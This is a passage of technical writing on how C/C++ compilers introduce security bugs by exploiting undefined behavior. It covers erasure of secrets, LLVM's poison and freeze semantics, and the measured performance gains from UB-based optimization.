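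They also surveyed 62 people, mostly professional programmers, researchers and graduate students, with an average of seven years of experience in C. About 90% knew what undefined behavior is, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this assumption can introduce security bugs. Half knew of bugs such as the lost password erasure. Participants rated who is responsible for the two kinds of bug on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer) to 9 (entirely the compiler), and the averages were 5.8 and 5.9. The sample came from a few universities and companies and from the participants' own contacts, so the percentages are rough. They probably overstate what programmers in general know, since the survey sought out people from compiler projects and students of system security.

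Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) published a larger collection, *CISB-Bench*, for testing tools that detect such bugs. They retrieved 35,711 reports about GCC and LLVM and kept the 2,036 that included a complete C program they could compile. A keyword search and a language model then each selected promising cases, and two students reviewed the 429 programs that both had selected.

A program counts as a compiler-introduced security bug if the compiler caused or enabled the failure, if its action changed the program's behavior or a protection the programmer had asked for, and if that change affects security. The reviewers agreed on 86% of the programs, and a doctoral researcher decided the rest. The result was 280 bugs and 149 cases that look similar but do not qualify.

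One of the 280 resembles the hidden overflow above. A programmer asked Clang to check that array accesses stay within bounds. Clang checked `p->array[size]`, but not when the program first computed the address `&p->array[size]` and then read from it. One of the 149 involves a program that prints a variable it never set. The programmer introduced that unsafe read, and the person who reported it complained only that GCC had given no warning.

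The three conditions do not require the compiler to have followed the standard, so the 280 include plain compiler errors and cannot all be counted with the 122 as evidence of a correctness-security gap. Only 8 of the 280 involve handling sensitive data, and no category covers timing. This fits the suspicion that programmers rarely report such losses to compiler developers, though Pradhan and colleagues did not design their collection to measure how common each kind is.

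### Telling the compiler what to keep

Programmers who know about the problem try to make the compiler treat the effect they need as observable. For the password, the most direct way uses the C standard's own list, which includes accesses to volatile objects:

```c
volatile char *p = password;
for (size_t i = 0; i < sizeof password; i++)
    p[i] = 0;
```

This worked with all three compilers that Yang and colleagues tested, but the standard they examined does not guarantee it. The pointer's type describes the array as volatile, but the array itself is not, and the standard lets each compiler decide whether such a write counts as a volatile access. The loop is also slow because it writes one byte per instruction, while an ordinary `memset` can write 16.

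OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, instead called `memset` through a volatile function pointer. The compiler must read the pointer each time, so it cannot tell which function will run. It could still legally add a check that skips the call when the pointer points to `memset`, but Yang and colleagues knew of no compiler that does this.

A special library function is simpler to use. Windows has `SecureZeroMemory`, which Microsoft's compiler never removes, and OpenBSD has `explicit_bzero`. The 2011 C standard introduced `memset_s`, but only in an optional part that the main C libraries did not adopt. The 2024 edition adds `memset_explicit`, a version of `memset` for sensitive data that is meant to survive optimization. These functions run about as fast as an ordinary `memset`. But they erase only the memory they are given, and the compiler may have left copies of the password elsewhere.

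Programmers also have to remember to call these functions. Of the eleven security projects that Yang and colleagues examined, four had an erasing function that could fail, and another four had a reliable one but sometimes called plain `memset` instead. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had a reliable function and used it consistently.

A compiler barrier is an empty piece of assembly code marked as possibly reading or changing memory. It adds no instructions, so it has almost no overhead beyond the write it protects. GCC keeps a `memset` in front of such a barrier, but Clang may delete the `memset` unless the barrier also includes the address of the erased data. Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks, used a barrier without the address. Xu and colleagues report that Linux developers had to repair their own barrier-based function, `memzero_explicit`, twice, once because of a GCC optimization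 and once for Clang.

None of these erasing functions helps with constant-time code, where the problem is that the compiler adds a branch rather than removes a write. Cryptographers often write the most sensitive routines directly in assembly, which compilers generally leave alone. Each processor architecture then needs its own routine, and according to Schneider and colleagues, in practice only the most popular architectures get one.

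Compiler flags can switch off the harmful optimizations instead. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, study which passes in GCC and LLVM break constant-time code and how programmers can disable them without modifying the compiler. Flags are a blunt tool, however. Xu and colleagues tested several settings on the bugs they could reproduce, and measured the running time on a standard set of programs:

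| Setting | Bugs prevented or detected (GCC / Clang) | Added running time (GCC / Clang) |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimization (`-O3`) | 10% / 16% | None (baseline) |
| Selected optimizations restricted or off | 61% / 48% | 24% / 8% |
| No optimization (`-O0`) | 68% / 80% | 211% / 170% |

Compilers still make some rewrites even at `-O0`, and what a flag does can change in the next release. Linux developers once chose a lower optimization level for a comparison function so that the compiler would not make it stop at the first mismatch. They later replaced this fix because a future compiler might apply that optimization at the lower level too.

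Protecting behavior slows programs much less when a compiler writer knows exactly what to protect. Yang and colleagues changed Clang to keep any dead store that looks like an erasure, which writes a constant value over a fixed number of bytes just before a variable goes out of scope. Programs slowed down by less than 1%. Isemann and colleagues changed only the optimizations that hide errors from AddressSanitizer. The sanitizer normally adds 91% to a program's running time. It added 95% with their changes, and would have added 380% with all optimization turned off.

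### Choosing the observers

A compiler writer could object that this list of protections has no end. For example, an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can sometimes build an attack from short fragments of the program's own machine code. Few programmers have ever thought about how useful those fragments are. *Not So Fast* (Brown, Pruett and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,187 compiled versions of 20 programs and found that the large majority of individual optimizations made the available fragments slightly more useful to an attacker.

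Disabling one of the optimizations responsible made programs 14% slower on average. A compiler that had to preserve the exact set of fragments could change almost no instructions. If it also had to preserve running time, it could not optimize at all, and a literal reading of Hyrum's law would have the same effect.

None of the protections above requires the optimizer to preserve everything, so the objection to preserving everything does not apply to them. The optimizer may make constant-time code ten times faster as long as the speedup is the same for every key. An erased password must be gone from memory when the function returns, however many instructions that takes. Each requirement covers only what a particular observer can see, such as an attacker who times the code or reads leftover memory, so the optimizer can change everything else.

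Somebody still has to choose the observers, and a compiler cannot do it reliably because whether a variable is secret depends on what the program is for. D'Silva and colleagues therefore suggest that programmers mark regions of code with one of two new keywords. In a region marked `secure`, the compiler would leave data in memory exactly as the source does, and in one marked `lockstep`, it would also preserve timing. The compiler would fully optimize the rest of the program.

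The changes an agent may make to the shop's `top_customers` function also depend on who observes the output, even though no attacker is involved. If the only observer is the marketing team, which sees the names of the hundred best customers, the agent may regroup the additions and reorder ties as long as the same hundred names come out. It may not turn an error into a ranking, because the team would then receive a list where it used to receive none. If the accountant is also an observer, the agent must keep every digit and the order of tied customers unchanged, and speed up the code some other way.

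## How compilers reason from undefined behavior

Xu and colleagues traced most of the security bugs they studied to an assumption by the compiler, usually that undefined behavior (UB) never occurs. Real programs do contain UB, but the assumption follows from how the C standard treats operations whose results it does not define.

### Three ways to leave a result open

The C standard leaves some results to the compiler but still demands something of it, while for others it demands nothing. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper from the C committee's study group on UB, explains the differences:

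| Kind of behavior | What the compiler must do | Example in C |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined | Choose a behavior, document it and keep to it | The number of bits in an `int` |
| Unspecified | Choose one of the options the standard allows | Whether `max(f(), g())` calls `f` or `g` first |
| Undefined | Nothing | Writing to `a[7]` when `a` has five elements |

A programmer can work with the first two kinds. The program calls both `f` and `g`, whichever order the compiler picks. A compiler may offer its own guarantee even where behavior is undefined. For example, GCC and Clang make signed integers (those that can be negative) wrap around on overflow when given the option `-fwrapv`.

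Some undefined behavior comes from differences between processors. According to *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025), C's designers wanted each basic operation to compile to a single machine instruction on every computer of the time. Processors then represented negative numbers in different ways, so an addition that overflowed gave different results on different machines. Processors now represent negative numbers the same way, but they still handle some shifts differently. Shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places leaves it unchanged on an x86 processor but gives 0 on a 32-bit ARM processor. If C required either result, compilers would have to add extra instructions on the other processor.

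Other operations are undefined because detecting the error would take too much work at run time. To catch every write past the end of an array, a program would have to track each array's length and check the index against it on every access. Svoboda adds that if the standard required a program to exit after such a write, then `a[24] = 0` on a five-element array would become a valid way to end a program.

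Undefined behavior originally spared compilers work. A rationale published with the 1999 standard, quoted in *Taming the Demons* (Uecker, 2023), describes it as a license "not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". Popescu and Lopes recount that compiler developers only later realized they could also use it to infer facts about the program.

### From permission to assumption

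If an operation is undefined under some condition, such as division when the divisor is zero, the language standard allows any outcome in a run where that condition holds. The optimized code therefore only has to be correct in runs where the condition does not hold, so the compiler can assume the divisor is not zero when it simplifies the program.

Svoboda illustrates this with the expression `(x * 4) / 4`, which in ordinary arithmetic equals `x`. If `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, results wrap around under the standard. When `x` is 2,000,000,000, the multiplication gives 3,705,032,704 and the division then gives 926,258,176, so the compiler has to keep both operations. If `x` is signed, overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume that the multiplication did not overflow and replace the expression with `x`.

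The same reasoning turns the comparison `a + b > a` into `b > 0`, where `a` and `b` are of type `int`:

1. If `a + b` overflows, the source is undefined and either answer is acceptable.
2. If it does not overflow, the computer's sum is the true sum.
3. Subtracting `a` from both sides of the comparison leaves `b > 0`.

The target saves an addition. But suppose `a` is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit `int`, and `b` is 1. On an ordinary processor the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the comparison comes out false without the optimization and true with it. Programmers often write this kind of comparison to find out whether an addition will overflow:

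```c
if (x + 1 > x)
    x++;
```

Here `b` is 1, so the condition becomes `1 > 0`, and many compilers remove the test and always increment `x`. A safe test compares before adding, as in `if (x < INT_MAX)`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int` value.

A loop shows why compiler writers want this freedom:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit computer, an `int` usually has 32 bits and a memory address has 64. In every round, the program must extend `i` to 64 bits before it can compute the address of `a[i]`. The compiler would rather use a 64-bit counter from the start, which on such a computer looks like this (`long` has 64 bits on Linux):

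```c
long n2 = n;
for (long i = 0; i <= n2; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

The two counters take the same values unless `n` is 2,147,483,647. If signed overflow wrapped around, the 32-bit counter would jump from that value to −2,147,483,648, which is still at most `n`, so the loop would never end. With the 64-bit counter, the loop ends when the counter reaches 2,147,483,648. Because the overflow is undefined, the compiler may ignore this case. Popescu and Lopes put the gain for this loop at up to 40% on some processors. If the condition were `i < n`, the counter could not overflow, and the rewrite would be correct even with wraparound.

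The best-known case comes from a Linux driver for virtual network devices:

```c
unsigned tun_chr_poll(struct file *file) {
    struct tun_file *tfile = file->private_data;
    struct tun_struct *tun = __tun_get(tfile);
    struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
    if (!tun)
        return POLLERR;
    ...
}
```

The function obtains a pointer, `tun`, which may be null, meaning that it points to nothing. The programmer wanted to return an error in that case, but put the check one line too late:

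1. The expression `tun->sk` reads memory through the pointer. If `tun` is null, this is undefined.
2. The compiler may therefore assume that `tun` is not null from this line on.
3. The condition `!tun`, which is true only for a null pointer, must then be false.
4. Code behind a false condition never runs, so the compiler deletes the check.

Reading through a null pointer normally crashes, because no memory is mapped at address zero. But at the time, an attacker could map memory there. The read then succeeded, and without the check, the kernel used data the attacker controlled.

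Compilers now have an option, `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, that keeps such checks. Popescu and Lopes say it could have prevented this vulnerability, but they warn that a program with UB remains unpredictable even with such options.

The compiler can make all of these rewrites without finding a mistake in the program. Deleting code behind a condition that is always false is routine and usually welcome, so the programmer may get no warning. Svoboda notes that such bugs often stay hidden at the low optimization levels programmers use when developing and debugging, so they can get past many tests.

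### Effects on code before the fault

In `tun_chr_poll`, the compiler used a fact from one line to simplify a later one. It can also work in the other direction, as in this example from Uecker, where `x` is a global variable:

```c
int f(int a, int b) {
    x = b ? 42 : 43;
    return a / b;
}
```

The first line stores 42 if `b` is nonzero and 43 otherwise. Every call that executes this line then divides by `b`, which does not change in between. The compiler may assume that `b` is nonzero at the division, so it may also assume this one line earlier and always store 42. When `b` is zero, the program stores the wrong number before it reaches the faulty division. Programmers call this time travel, although the compiler has only used later code to optimize an earlier line.

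Storing a number in an ordinary variable is not observable behavior, so the as-if rule gives the compiler room here anyway. It is more troubling if the function prints the number:

```c
printf("%d\n", b ? 42 : 43);
return a / b;
```

Uecker distinguishes two readings of the standard. On the abstract reading, UB anywhere in a run invalidates the whole run, so the program may print 42 even if `b` is zero. On the concrete reading, only the faulty operation is exempt from the standard's requirements, and the program must print 43 first. Uecker argues for the concrete reading with the example of a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and then prints a status message. Engineers should be able to prove that the shutdown happens even if the code for the message has a bug.

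Uecker argues that the stricter reading sacrifices little speed, because compilers can rarely exploit the looser one. The program calls `printf` before the division, and a compiler generally cannot assume that a function returns. The function might end the program or loop forever, so the division would never happen. Uecker found only a few cases in which a compiler carried an assumption back past a call, and in those cases the compiler also broke programs without any UB. Volatile accesses are the exception. They are observable but involve no call, and some compilers did move a division that could fail in front of one.

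C23, the 2024 edition of the C standard, adopts the concrete reading in a note to its definition of UB. Observable behavior before the undefined operation must appear as the standard specifies. Knothe and Bringmann's refinement rule likewise requires the target to keep the trace up to that point.

C++ used to take the opposite position. Its standard placed no requirement on a run with undefined behavior, "not even with regard to operations preceding the first undefined operation". *Partial program correctness* (Herring, 2025) gives the example of a function that logs a message when a pointer is null and then uses the pointer anyway. If the logging function always returned, a compiler could legally delete both the test and the message, though Herring notes that no current compiler did so.

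C++26 introduces observable checkpoints to prevent this. If a checkpoint lies between an operation and any later undefined behavior, the program must still produce the operation's observable effects. Delivering data to a file creates a checkpoint automatically, and programmers can add others by calling `std::observable_checkpoint()`. Volatile accesses do not count as checkpoints because the committee could not agree on whether they should. GCC's developers added support in October 2025 (GCC *Bug 119060*, 2025).

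So both languages have limited time travel, but only for observable behavior. A compiler may still store 42 in the first version of `f` and delete the check in `tun_chr_poll`, which comes after the faulty read.

The committees are also removing UB itself. Uecker (2026) reports in *Ghosts and Demons* that by August 2026 the C committee had voted to eliminate 45 items from the standard's list of UB for the next edition. Signed overflow and reading through a null pointer are still on the list, so the rewrites that depend on them remain legal. In *A framework for systematically addressing undefined behaviour in the C++ Standard*, Doumler and Berne (2026) count 82 explicit cases in the core language. They propose run-time checks for many of them, and well-defined replacement behavior where possible, in time for C++29.

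### Immediate and deferred UB in LLVM

Compilers also need a notion of UB for their own intermediate representation, and C's version does not work well there. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, explain the problem with this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    a[i] = x + 1;
```

The sum never changes, so the compiler could avoid repeated work by computing it once before the loop. But if `x` is `INT_MAX` and `n` is zero, the source never performs the addition, while the target performs it and overflows. If overflow immediately made the whole program undefined, the target would have undefined behavior that the source lacked, and the move would be illegal.

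LLVM therefore distinguishes two classes. Immediate UB covers operations that can crash the processor or corrupt memory, such as dividing by zero or writing through an invalid pointer. Deferred UB covers operations that are safe to execute but may produce a meaningless result. The program's behavior becomes undefined only if it uses that result in certain ways. In the example, if the loop runs zero times, the program never uses the sum, so the compiler may move the addition.

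LLVM has two kinds of meaningless result. The older one, `undef`, stands for an arbitrary value of the right type, and each use may produce a different one. This helps with variables that the program has not set yet, because the compiler need not reserve a register to hold a consistent value. But it also makes some ordinary algebraic rewrites invalid. If `x` is `undef`, `2 * x` is some even number, but `x + x` may be odd, because the two uses of `x` may differ. Replacing `2 * x` with `x + x` could therefore produce results that the original code could not.

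For overflow, `undef` is too weak. The table shows what happens to the rewrite from `a + b > a` to `b > 0` when `a` is `INT_MAX` and `b` is 1, under four possible definitions of signed overflow:

| Result of the overflow | `a + b > a` | `b > 0` | Is the rewrite correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum wraps around | False | True | No |
| The sum is `undef` | False, as no `int` exceeds `INT_MAX` | True | No |
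| The sum is `poison` | `poison` | True | Yes |
| Immediate UB | Undefined | True | Yes, but the addition can no longer move out of a loop |

LLVM uses the third definition. The value `poison` marks a result as invalid, and most instructions that receive `poison` also return it. In the table, it spreads from the sum to the comparison, and a target may replace `poison` with any value, including true. Under the semantics that Lee and colleagues proposed, a program has immediate UB if it branches on `poison`, using it to decide which code to run next. Storing to a `poison` address has the same effect.

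Clang attaches the flag `nsw`, for "no signed wrap", to additions of signed integers, which makes the result `poison` if the addition overflows. Without the flag, LLVM's addition wraps around. Widening a 32-bit loop counter also depends on `poison`. If overflow produced `undef` instead, widening could change the behavior of a loop that runs while its counter is at most `n`. When `n` is `INT_MAX`, every 32-bit value is at most `n`, so the original loop would continue after the overflow, but the widened counter would exceed `n` and the loop would stop.

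Lee and colleagues introduced an instruction called `freeze` for cases where the compiler has to stop `poison` from spreading. It returns an ordinary value unchanged. If it receives `poison`, it picks an arbitrary value, and every later use of the result gets that same value. They also proposed removing `undef`, because developers found two kinds of deferred UB too hard to reason about. LLVM has had `freeze` since version 10, but Popescu and Lopes still described both `undef` and `poison` in 2025.

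### A rewrite that adds undefined behavior

An optimizer may rely on UB in the source, but it must not add any. This is easy to get wrong, even in a rewrite as simple as merging two nested conditions. Consider a program that adds an item to a list only if there is room, and that carefully avoids overflow:

```c
if (count < INT_MAX)
    if (count + 1 < limit)
        add_item();
```

A single branch is often faster than two, so a compiler might turn `if (x) { if (y) ... }` into `if (x & y) ...`. The `&` operator evaluates both sides and is true only if both are true. The two versions are logically equivalent.

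When `count` is `INT_MAX`, `x` is false in the source, so the program never uses `y`. In the target, the addition overflows and `y` is `poison`. LLVM's `&` returns `poison` if either side is `poison`, even if the other is false. The target branches on that result, which is immediate UB, whereas the source skips the call. *Alive2 Part 2*, by Lopes and Regehr, reports mistakes of this type in several LLVM passes, found by running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests.

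A processor that ran this target directly would do no harm, since false combined with any bit is false. The danger comes from later passes, which may reason from the new UB:

1. The program branches on `x & y`, so `y` is not `poison`.
2. Then `count + 1` did not overflow, and `count` is less than `INT_MAX`.
3. The condition `x` is therefore always true, and the compiler can drop it.

The remaining test is `if (count + 1 < limit)`. When `count` is at its maximum, the sum wraps around to a large negative number on an ordinary processor, the test succeeds, and the program calls `add_item` in the case the programmer had excluded. A person or coding agent would create the same fault by combining the conditions in the C source with `&` instead of `&&`.

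The fix is to write `if (x & freeze(y))`. If `y` is `poison`, `freeze` turns it into true or false, and since `x` is false, the combined condition is false either way. Skipping the merge would also be correct, but LLVM's developers generally do not accept the loss of speed. According to Lopes and Regehr, `freeze` itself rarely slows the code much, but it can block other optimizations, especially in loops.

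Some wrong rewrites arose because LLVM's passes relied on conflicting definitions of a branch on `poison`. Lee and colleagues describe two such passes. Loop unswitching moves the test of an unchanging condition from inside a loop to in front of it. If the loop runs zero times, the original program never tests the condition, so the move is correct only if branching on `poison` is a harmless arbitrary choice. Global value numbering replaces a value with one that must be equal to it, such as `t` with `y` after `if (t == y)`. When `y` is `poison`, this is correct only if the branch was already undefined. Each pass was correct under its own definition, but together they could turn a correct program into a wrong one. Making the branch undefined justifies global value numbering, but loop unswitching then has to freeze the condition it moves.

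### A fault or a promise

The late check in `tun_chr_poll` was a mistake. But programmers also use UB deliberately, to tell the optimizer something it could not work out for itself. C and its compilers offer several ways to do this:

- **`restrict`:** This keyword on a pointer promises that the program will not also reach the data it changes through that pointer by another route. LLVM can move a repeated read of `width` out of a loop only if the writes to `out` do not overlap with it. Declaring `out` as `restrict` supplies that fact.
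- **`__builtin_assume`:** In Clang, `__builtin_assume(n % 8 == 0)` promises that `n` is a multiple of eight. The compiler can then process eight elements at a time without adding code for a remainder.
- **`unreachable()`:** This promises that the program never gets to a certain point. After `if (x > 4) unreachable();`, the compiler may assume that `x` is at most 4.

If a promise is false, the program has undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume the promise is true, just as it assumes a divisor is not zero.

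Logically, `if (x > 4) x /= 0;` gives the compiler the same information as the example with `unreachable()`, because dividing by zero is also undefined. Svoboda argues that a compiler should still accept `unreachable()` as a statement by the programmer, but treat a division that can only fail as an error and warn about it if it detects one. Code alone doesn't always show what the programmer intended. Popescu and Lopes found a program that deliberately writes to address zero in order to crash, although the standard lets the compiler do anything in that case.

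A compiler can also pass guarantees about the code to its own later stages. Lee and colleagues give an example in Swift, where a program must stop if an integer overflows. A function keeps only the lowest 16 bits of each of two numbers and adds them. The sum can be at most 131,070, so the Swift compiler leaves out the overflow check and marks the addition with `nsw`. Later passes can then assume the addition won't overflow without proving it again, which may take a lot of computation or be impossible once earlier passes have discarded information. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmark suite is marked this way. The language stays safe because the compiler proves that the addition can't overflow before marking it.

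Programmers can make promises to a compiler without proving them. Popescu and Lopes found that draco, a library for compressing 3D graphics, marks some functions as `pure` even though they are not. Programmers use this annotation, an extension that many C compilers support, to promise that a function only computes a result and changes nothing else. If a program calls such a function twice with the same arguments and nothing changes in between, the compiler may skip the second call and reuse the first result. If the function does change something, skipping the second call also skips that change.

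## The dispute over exploiting undefined behavior

Many C programmers think a compiler should never delete a check like the one in `tun_chr_poll`, whatever the standard permits. Chris Lattner, the architect of Clang, wrote the best-known defense of the practice, a series on the LLVM Project Blog called *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior* (2011). The compiler writers' case rests on four premises:

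1. A program that executes UB has no meaning to preserve. John Regehr, one of Alive2's developers, writes in *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* (2012) that a compiler has "no obligations at all" toward a run that contains UB.
2. Programmers can avoid UB. In part 2 of the series, Lattner shows a compiler deleting an overflow check and adds that the fix is simple: compare with `INT_MAX` instead.
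3. Exploiting UB makes programs notably faster. Lattner describes what C would lose if it defined each kind of UB. Nuno Lopes, another of Alive2's developers, wrote in *RE: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C* (2023) that the gains from some kinds are not negligible.
4. A compiler cannot tell intended code from a mistake. Lattner argues in part 3 that an optimizer that finds unreachable code cannot know whether the programmer made an error or left something harmless behind.

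If the source has no meaning to preserve, the compiler may legally delete the check. But that won't satisfy a programmer whose check was deleted, so the compiler's defenders also need the claims about avoidability, speed and intent.

### Does the program still mean anything?

Under refinement, the claim about meaning is true by definition. Once a run reaches UB, B(S) contains every possible continuation, so no target can be wrong from that point on. The critics dispute the reading of the standard that this definition relies on.

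The 1999 C standard "imposes no requirements" on undefined behavior. A note lists possible responses, from "ignoring the situation completely with unpredictable results" to stopping the compilation or the program. In *undefined behavior and the purpose of c* (2018), Victor Yodaiken objects that this list was part of the rule until the 1999 edition moved it to a note, and notes in ISO standards are not binding. Compiler writers then concluded that they could assume undefined behavior never happens. Yodaiken points out that they assume this even when their compilers generate code that produces the supposedly impossible condition. For example, a compiler may remove an overflow check even though the addition it compiles can still overflow and wrap around on an ordinary processor.

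A compiler writer can answer that deleting the check is one way of ignoring the situation, with unpredictable results. The text of the standard probably can't settle the dispute.

In *Re: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C* (2023), the programmer Kaz Kylheku argues against the assumption that programs never execute undefined behavior (UB). If programmers were infallible, a compiler could safely rule out any interpretation of their code that involves UB and treat code that could only execute UB as unreachable. But across tens of thousands of lines of C, the assumption will probably be wrong several times.

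Regehr's own post shows where the premise leads if taken literally. If a programmer adds the line `-1<<1;` at the start of a program, every run contains UB, because left-shifting a negative number is undefined in C99. The compiler could then report success without producing any code. Regehr also ran an integer error detector on SPEC CINT 2006, a set of programs compiler developers use to compare speed, and found that most of them executed UB. By the same logic, a compiler could make those programs "almost infinitely faster" by compiling them to nothing.

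No compiler vendor does this, because the programs would fail the benchmark. Regehr concludes that anyone who expects the specified results from these programs is asking for an undocumented dialect of C, in which compilers exploit UB only sometimes. When a reader asked why anyone would want the more aggressive optimizer, Regehr replied that the absurdity was the point of the post. Compiler writers already choose which undefined programs to keep working. The premise allows them to break the others but gives no basis for deciding when they should.

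### Can programmers avoid it?

In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (2013), Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues measured how often programmers write code that compilers may delete because of undefined behavior. They compare C with an imaginary dialect in which signed overflow wraps around and a null pointer points to address zero. They call code unstable if a C compiler may change it in a way that would alter the program's behavior in the dialect. For example, if `x` is a signed integer, a C compiler may replace the check `x + 100 < x` with false, but in the dialect the check is true when `x` is close to its maximum.

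Their tool, Stack, looks for such code by optimizing a program twice, first without assuming that UB never happens and then with that assumption. It reports any code that it could remove or simplify only the second time.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran Stack on software such as the Linux kernel, Python and the database Postgres. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs it found. The researchers then checked every package in a release of Debian, a Linux distribution. Of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++ code, 3,471 (about 40%) had at least one piece of unstable code. The share of packages that were actually broken may be lower, because some reports concern checks that were redundant anyway, and others concern code that no compiler of the time would have removed.

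One case from Postgres shows how hard UB can be to avoid even for experienced programmers who know about the problem. The database divided two 64-bit integers and then tested the result for overflow:

```c
int64_t result = arg1 / arg2;
if (arg2 == -1 && arg1 < 0 && result <= 0)
    ereport(ERROR, ...);
```

The only overflow occurs when −2⁶³ is divided by −1, because the largest 64-bit integer is 2⁶³ − 1. The developers assumed that the result would wrap around to −2⁶³. On 64-bit x86 processors the division instead stops the program, so anyone who could send the database a query could crash it. Wang and colleagues proposed testing for these two numbers before dividing. The developers preferred a test of their own:

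```c
if (arg1 != 0 && ((-arg1 < 0) == (arg1 < 0)))
    ereport(ERROR, ...);
```

They reasoned that negation changes the sign of every nonzero integer except −2⁶³. But negating −2⁶³ also overflows, so a compiler may treat this condition as always false. None of the compilers the researchers tried did so. GCC did exploit the undefined behavior in a similar check in plan9port, a collection of Unix tools, which caused a function for printing integers to print minus signs endlessly when given the smallest integer.

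Wang and colleagues call such code a time bomb, because a later compiler may remove a check that today's compilers keep. They tried six unstable checks on twelve compilers, and each compiler deleted at least one. For GCC and Clang, they also tested older versions:

| Compiler | Year | Checks deleted, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| GCC 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| GCC 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
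| GCC 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |
| Clang 1.0 | 2009 | 1 |
| Clang 3.3 | 2013 | 3 |

A program that passes every test today may therefore fail after a compiler update, even if its source hasn't changed. Three of the compilers deleted a check even at their lowest optimization level.

Much newer evidence suggests that UB is still common. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, compiled a Linux desktop with GCC's undefined-behavior sanitizer and performed 59 everyday tasks on it, such as watching a video and adding 2 + 2 in the calculator. The sanitizer reported UB at nearly 11,000 different places in the source code of 32 programs and libraries. Logging in alone produced more than 500 warnings. Most of the warnings came from a single graphics library, Mesa, and sanitizers raise some false alarms, so the total is weak evidence about a typical program, but it does show that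 ordinary computer use still executes UB.

Lattner largely concedes the point. In Part 2 of the series, he describes large bodies of C code as land mines waiting to explode, and says there is no good way to determine whether a large program is free of UB. He recommends tools such as run-time checks and static analyzers, which examine a program without running it, to find some of the errors.

Anton Ertl, a compiler researcher at the Vienna University of Technology, replies in *Re: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C* (2023) that run-time checks find an error only if some test triggers it. For example, if a compiler has removed a check against oversized inputs, developers need a test with such an input to discover the removal. Rewriting code to remove undefined behavior can also make it slower. Ertl estimates that removing all undefined behavior from Gforth, a system for running Forth programs,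 would make it more than three times slower.

Programmers can usually avoid a particular instance of UB once someone points it out. Avoiding all UB in a large C program is much harder, and the evidence suggests that few projects manage it. In 2012, Regehr found that even GCC and Clang executed UB while compiling an empty program.

### How much speed does it buy?

Lattner makes his argument about speed by going through UB one kind at a time. Defining some kinds would require the extra instructions for shifts and array checks described in the previous section. If C defined unset variables as zero, programs would also have to clear large arrays that they were about to overwrite anyway.

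Lattner's most striking example involves the type rules, often called strict aliasing. With some exceptions, C forbids a program to access an object of one type as if it had another, such as reading a pointer as a floating-point number. Consider this loop:

```c
float *P;
void zero_array(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 10000; ++i)
        P[i] = 0.0f;
}
```

Because `P` is a pointer and the loop writes only floating-point numbers, the compiler may assume that no write changes `P` itself. It replaces the loop with one call to `memset` that clears 40,000 bytes. Without the type rules, `P` might point to its own location in memory, and the first write could change where the others go, so the compiler would have to keep all 10,000 writes, which Lattner says is several times slower.

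Such examples show how much a single loop can gain, but most programs spend only part of their time in such loops. Early measurements of whole programs supported the critics. In a 2012 experiment summarized by Ertl, Wang and other researchers compiled the SPEC CINT 2006 programs with and without several UB-based optimizations. Ten of the twelve programs showed no significant difference. The other two ran 6% to 12% faster with the optimizations, depending on the program and compiler. In each of these two, the whole difference came from one place in the source code, and a small edit there recovered the speed without the optimizations. Ertl calculates an overall gain of 1.7% with Clang.

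Ertl also tested eight versions of a program for the traveling salesman problem, each optimized further by hand than the last. Clang produced identical machine code with and without the UB-based optimizations. With GCC, the UB-based optimizations changed the speed by −5% to +4%. The hand optimization made the program 2.7 times as fast. Ertl concludes that programmers would do better to spend their time on such improvements than on removing UB.

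In January 2023, Lucian Popescu asked for comments on a planned study of the question. Popescu expected to show that these optimizations bring more risk than speed. Lopes disagreed, citing a loop that ran 39% faster thanks to UB, and warned that a fair comparison would be difficult. LLVM's own passes use UB to record facts they have proved, so turning off all reasoning from UB would also discard those facts. Lopes suggested measuring each kind of UB separately, and the two later did the study together. Lopes had expected the gains to matter, so it is hard to dismiss their results as the work of critics.

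Popescu and Lopes identified 18 aspects of undefined behavior that LLVM 16, released in March 2023, exploits for optimization. Existing compiler options could stop LLVM from exploiting six of them, and they added 12 new options for the rest. They compiled 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code, including a video encoder, a database and LLVM itself. They ran 129 performance tests on servers with Intel, AMD and ARM processors and treated changes of up to 2% in either direction as noise.

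The average effects were small. The Intel and AMD processors lost less performance than the ARM processor, probably because they can often execute a few extra instructions without taking longer. Switching off all 18 aspects together had a larger effect than switching off any one of them.

The researchers also compiled the programs with link-time optimization, in which the compiler optimizes code across files when it joins them into one program. This recovered many of the losses. On the ARM server, programs compiled this way ran faster on average when LLVM did not exploit UB.

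To find out why some programs changed more than others, Popescu and Lopes analyzed 12 cases in detail:

| Assessment | Cases | Change when LLVM stops exploiting one aspect of UB |
|---|---|---|
| Link-time optimization recovers the loss | 2 | simdjson −13% (two separate cases) |
| Moderate changes to LLVM could recover it | 5 | espeak −4.2%, jpegxl −4% and −2.2%, pbzip2 −3.2%, zstd −2.1% |
| Unrecoverable | 2 | simdjson −4%, SQLite −3% |
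| Bug in the program | 1 | John the Ripper −1% |
| The program became faster | 2 | jpegxl +7%, fftw +3% |

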